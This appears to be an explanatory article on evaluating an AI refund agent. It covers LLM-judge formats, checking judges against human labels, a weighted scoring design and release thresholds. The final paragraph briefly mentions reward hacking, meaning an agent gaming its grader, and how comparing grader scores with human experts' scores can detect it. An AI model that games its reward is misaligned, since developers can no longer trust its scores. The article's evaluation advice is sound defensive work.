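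OpenAI wrote this advice for products it is winding down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation platform, and existing customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI (2026) recommends moving tests to Promptfoo, an open-source tool, and validating any LLM judge recreated there before using it to decide whether an agent has got worse.

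### Matching the format to the purpose

Promptfoo's *LLM as a Judge* recommends pass/fail for release decisions and graduated scores for trend charts or borderline cases. Promptfoo's standard judge returns a pass/fail verdict and a score, so developers can use both.

| Purpose | What the score must provide | Suitable format |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to release an agent | A threshold | Pass/fail |
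| Checking that an update broke nothing | A clear alarm | Pass/fail on tasks the agent nearly always passes |
| Comparing two similar agents | Fine resolution | A graded total |
| Finding out what went wrong | Separate causes | One mark per criterion |
| Training | Differences between runs | A graded reward, or pass/fail if runs both pass and fail |

Raising an alarm at the first failed regression task can cause many false alarms. If an agent normally passes each of 50 tasks 99% of the time, at least one task fails by chance in about 40% of test sessions. An alarm set for three or more failures goes off by chance in only 1.4% of sessions, but still catches a fall to a 90% pass rate 89% of the time. Averaging graded scores can also hide a failure. If the identity check is worth a third of the refund score, skipping it in one run out of 50 lowers the average by less than 0.01.

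Comparing agents of similar quality requires finer scores, though some advisers prefer to have a judge compare the agents' work directly. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, Eugene Yan recommends direct comparison for subjective qualities such as tone, and scoring each answer separately for more objective ones. But a direct comparison doesn't show whether either agent is good enough to release.

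OpenAI's *Evaluate agent workflows* recommends diagnosing a problem by starting with the records of individual runs and asking specific questions, such as whether the agent chose the right tool. Once developers know what good work looks like, they can use a fixed set of tasks to compare versions repeatedly.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service combines several kinds of score. A graded reward trains the model, and separate graphs for each grader show whether it is improving on one at the expense of another. OpenAI then tests the finished model in 13 safety categories and blocks its release if too many examples fail in any one of them, even if it does well in the others.

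### Can anyone trust the finer judgements?

People who agree on an evaluation's purpose can still disagree about its scale. To compare two agents' tone, a developer could ask a judge for a score from 1 to 5, as in Anthropic's older guide, or add up several yes/no answers, as Husain would. The evidence on consistency doesn't clearly favour either format. The number of levels seems to matter less than whether the grader can check the criterion against facts.

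Defining every level of a scale reduces ambiguity but doesn't eliminate it. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide includes a five-level scale for grading answers about a fictional company's security policy. An answer gets 0.5 if it is partly right but speculative, and 0 if it invents details of the policy. One sample answer says that the company encrypts data in transit, which the policy never mentions. The guide gives it 0.5, but a judge could reasonably treat the claim as invented and give it 0.

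A developer can test whether a judge's finer marks reflect real differences in quality. OpenAI suggests having experts rank several answers and checking that the judge's scores follow the same order. The answers that are hardest to rank are the most useful for this test. If experts agree that one run deserves a 4 and another a 3, but the judge ranks such pairs correctly only about half the time, the developer should merge those levels or replace them with more specific questions.

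Pass/fail judges are easier to check, but they still need checking. Promptfoo recommends comparing the judge with people on 30 to 50 labelled examples, aiming for more than 90% agreement, and then testing it on examples that weren't used to write its instructions. Langfuse advises measuring accuracy on passes and failures separately, because a judge that passes nearly everything can still agree with people most of the time.

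Even with separate figures, 50 examples give only a rough estimate. If 25 of them are failures and the judge catches 23, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 98%.

### A scoring design for the refund agent

The refund task can use one set of marks for several purposes. Programs check two required items, that the agent verified the customer's identity before paying and that the database contains one refund of $40 to the right person. Another program checks the case log. An LLM judge decides in separate requests whether the agent explained the result and whether it was polite, answering "yes", "no" or "unknown" each time.

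In this example, a run passes if it meets both required items and at least two of the other three. As in the earlier comparison of rules, the graded score is 0 if either required item fails. Otherwise, identity and amount are worth 3 points each and the other items 1 point each.

| Run | Identity, amount, explanation, tone, log | Verdict | Graded figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Pass | 1.00 |
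| No case log | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | Pass | 0.89 |
| Judge unsure about the explanation | 1, 1, ?, 1, 1 | Pass | 0.89–1.00 |
| Check and refund only | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | Fail | 0.67 |
| No identity check | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Fail | 0 |

The program checks cost little to run but take time to write, and a mistake in a required check can give a good run a score of 0. For example, a check that looks only for a particular tool call to verify identity will give 0 to good runs in which the customer logged in instead.

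Judging each run takes two requests, or 1,000 for 500 runs. A majority vote of three judges would triple that to 3,000. Yes/no answers also don't show how rude a message was, though the developer could add a separate question about insults.

Allowing an "unknown" answer avoids a forced guess, but someone has to resolve it. If 80 of 100 runs pass, 10 fail and 10 depend on an unknown answer, the true pass rate could be anywhere from 80% to 90%. Leaving out the uncertain runs would give 89%, near the top of that range. People should review those runs, or the developer should report the whole range. In the table, the unknown answer doesn't affect the verdict, so a person needs to resolve it only if the graded figure matters.

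Storing all five marks and the transcript lets the developer change the weights or the pass rule later without running the agent again. The main drawback is having to protect the customer data in those transcripts.

A release decision also needs a rule for the whole set of runs. The shop might require that 95% of runs pass and that none include a payment without an identity check. If 300 independent runs include no such payment, the true rate is probably below 1% but may not be zero, and showing that it is below a stricter limit would take more runs.

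The graded score is useful for comparing agents, but the shop has to choose the weights, and the average can hide serious failures. Suppose one agent skips the identity check in 10% of runs and does everything else perfectly, while another always checks identity but never logs the case. The first averages 0.90 and the second 0.89. The developer should compare how often each agent fails a required item before looking at the average.

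People also need to check a sample of the grading. Suppose the graders pass 900 of 1,000 runs, and people review 50 random passes and 50 random failures. They find that 2 of the passes should have failed and 10 of the failures should have passed. The estimated number of good runs is then

900 × 48/50 + 100 × 10/50 = 864 + 20 = 884

so the pass rate is about 88%, not 90%. At three minutes per run, the review takes five hours. The developer has to repeat it whenever the agent or the judge changes.

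The graded score can also serve as a training reward, since it distinguishes several kinds of success and failure. But if the agent almost never checks identity, nearly every run gets 0, so the agent may first need to train on examples of correct refunds, which someone has to write. To detect reward hacking, OpenAI suggests comparing the grader's scores with human experts' scores, which adds to the cost of training.
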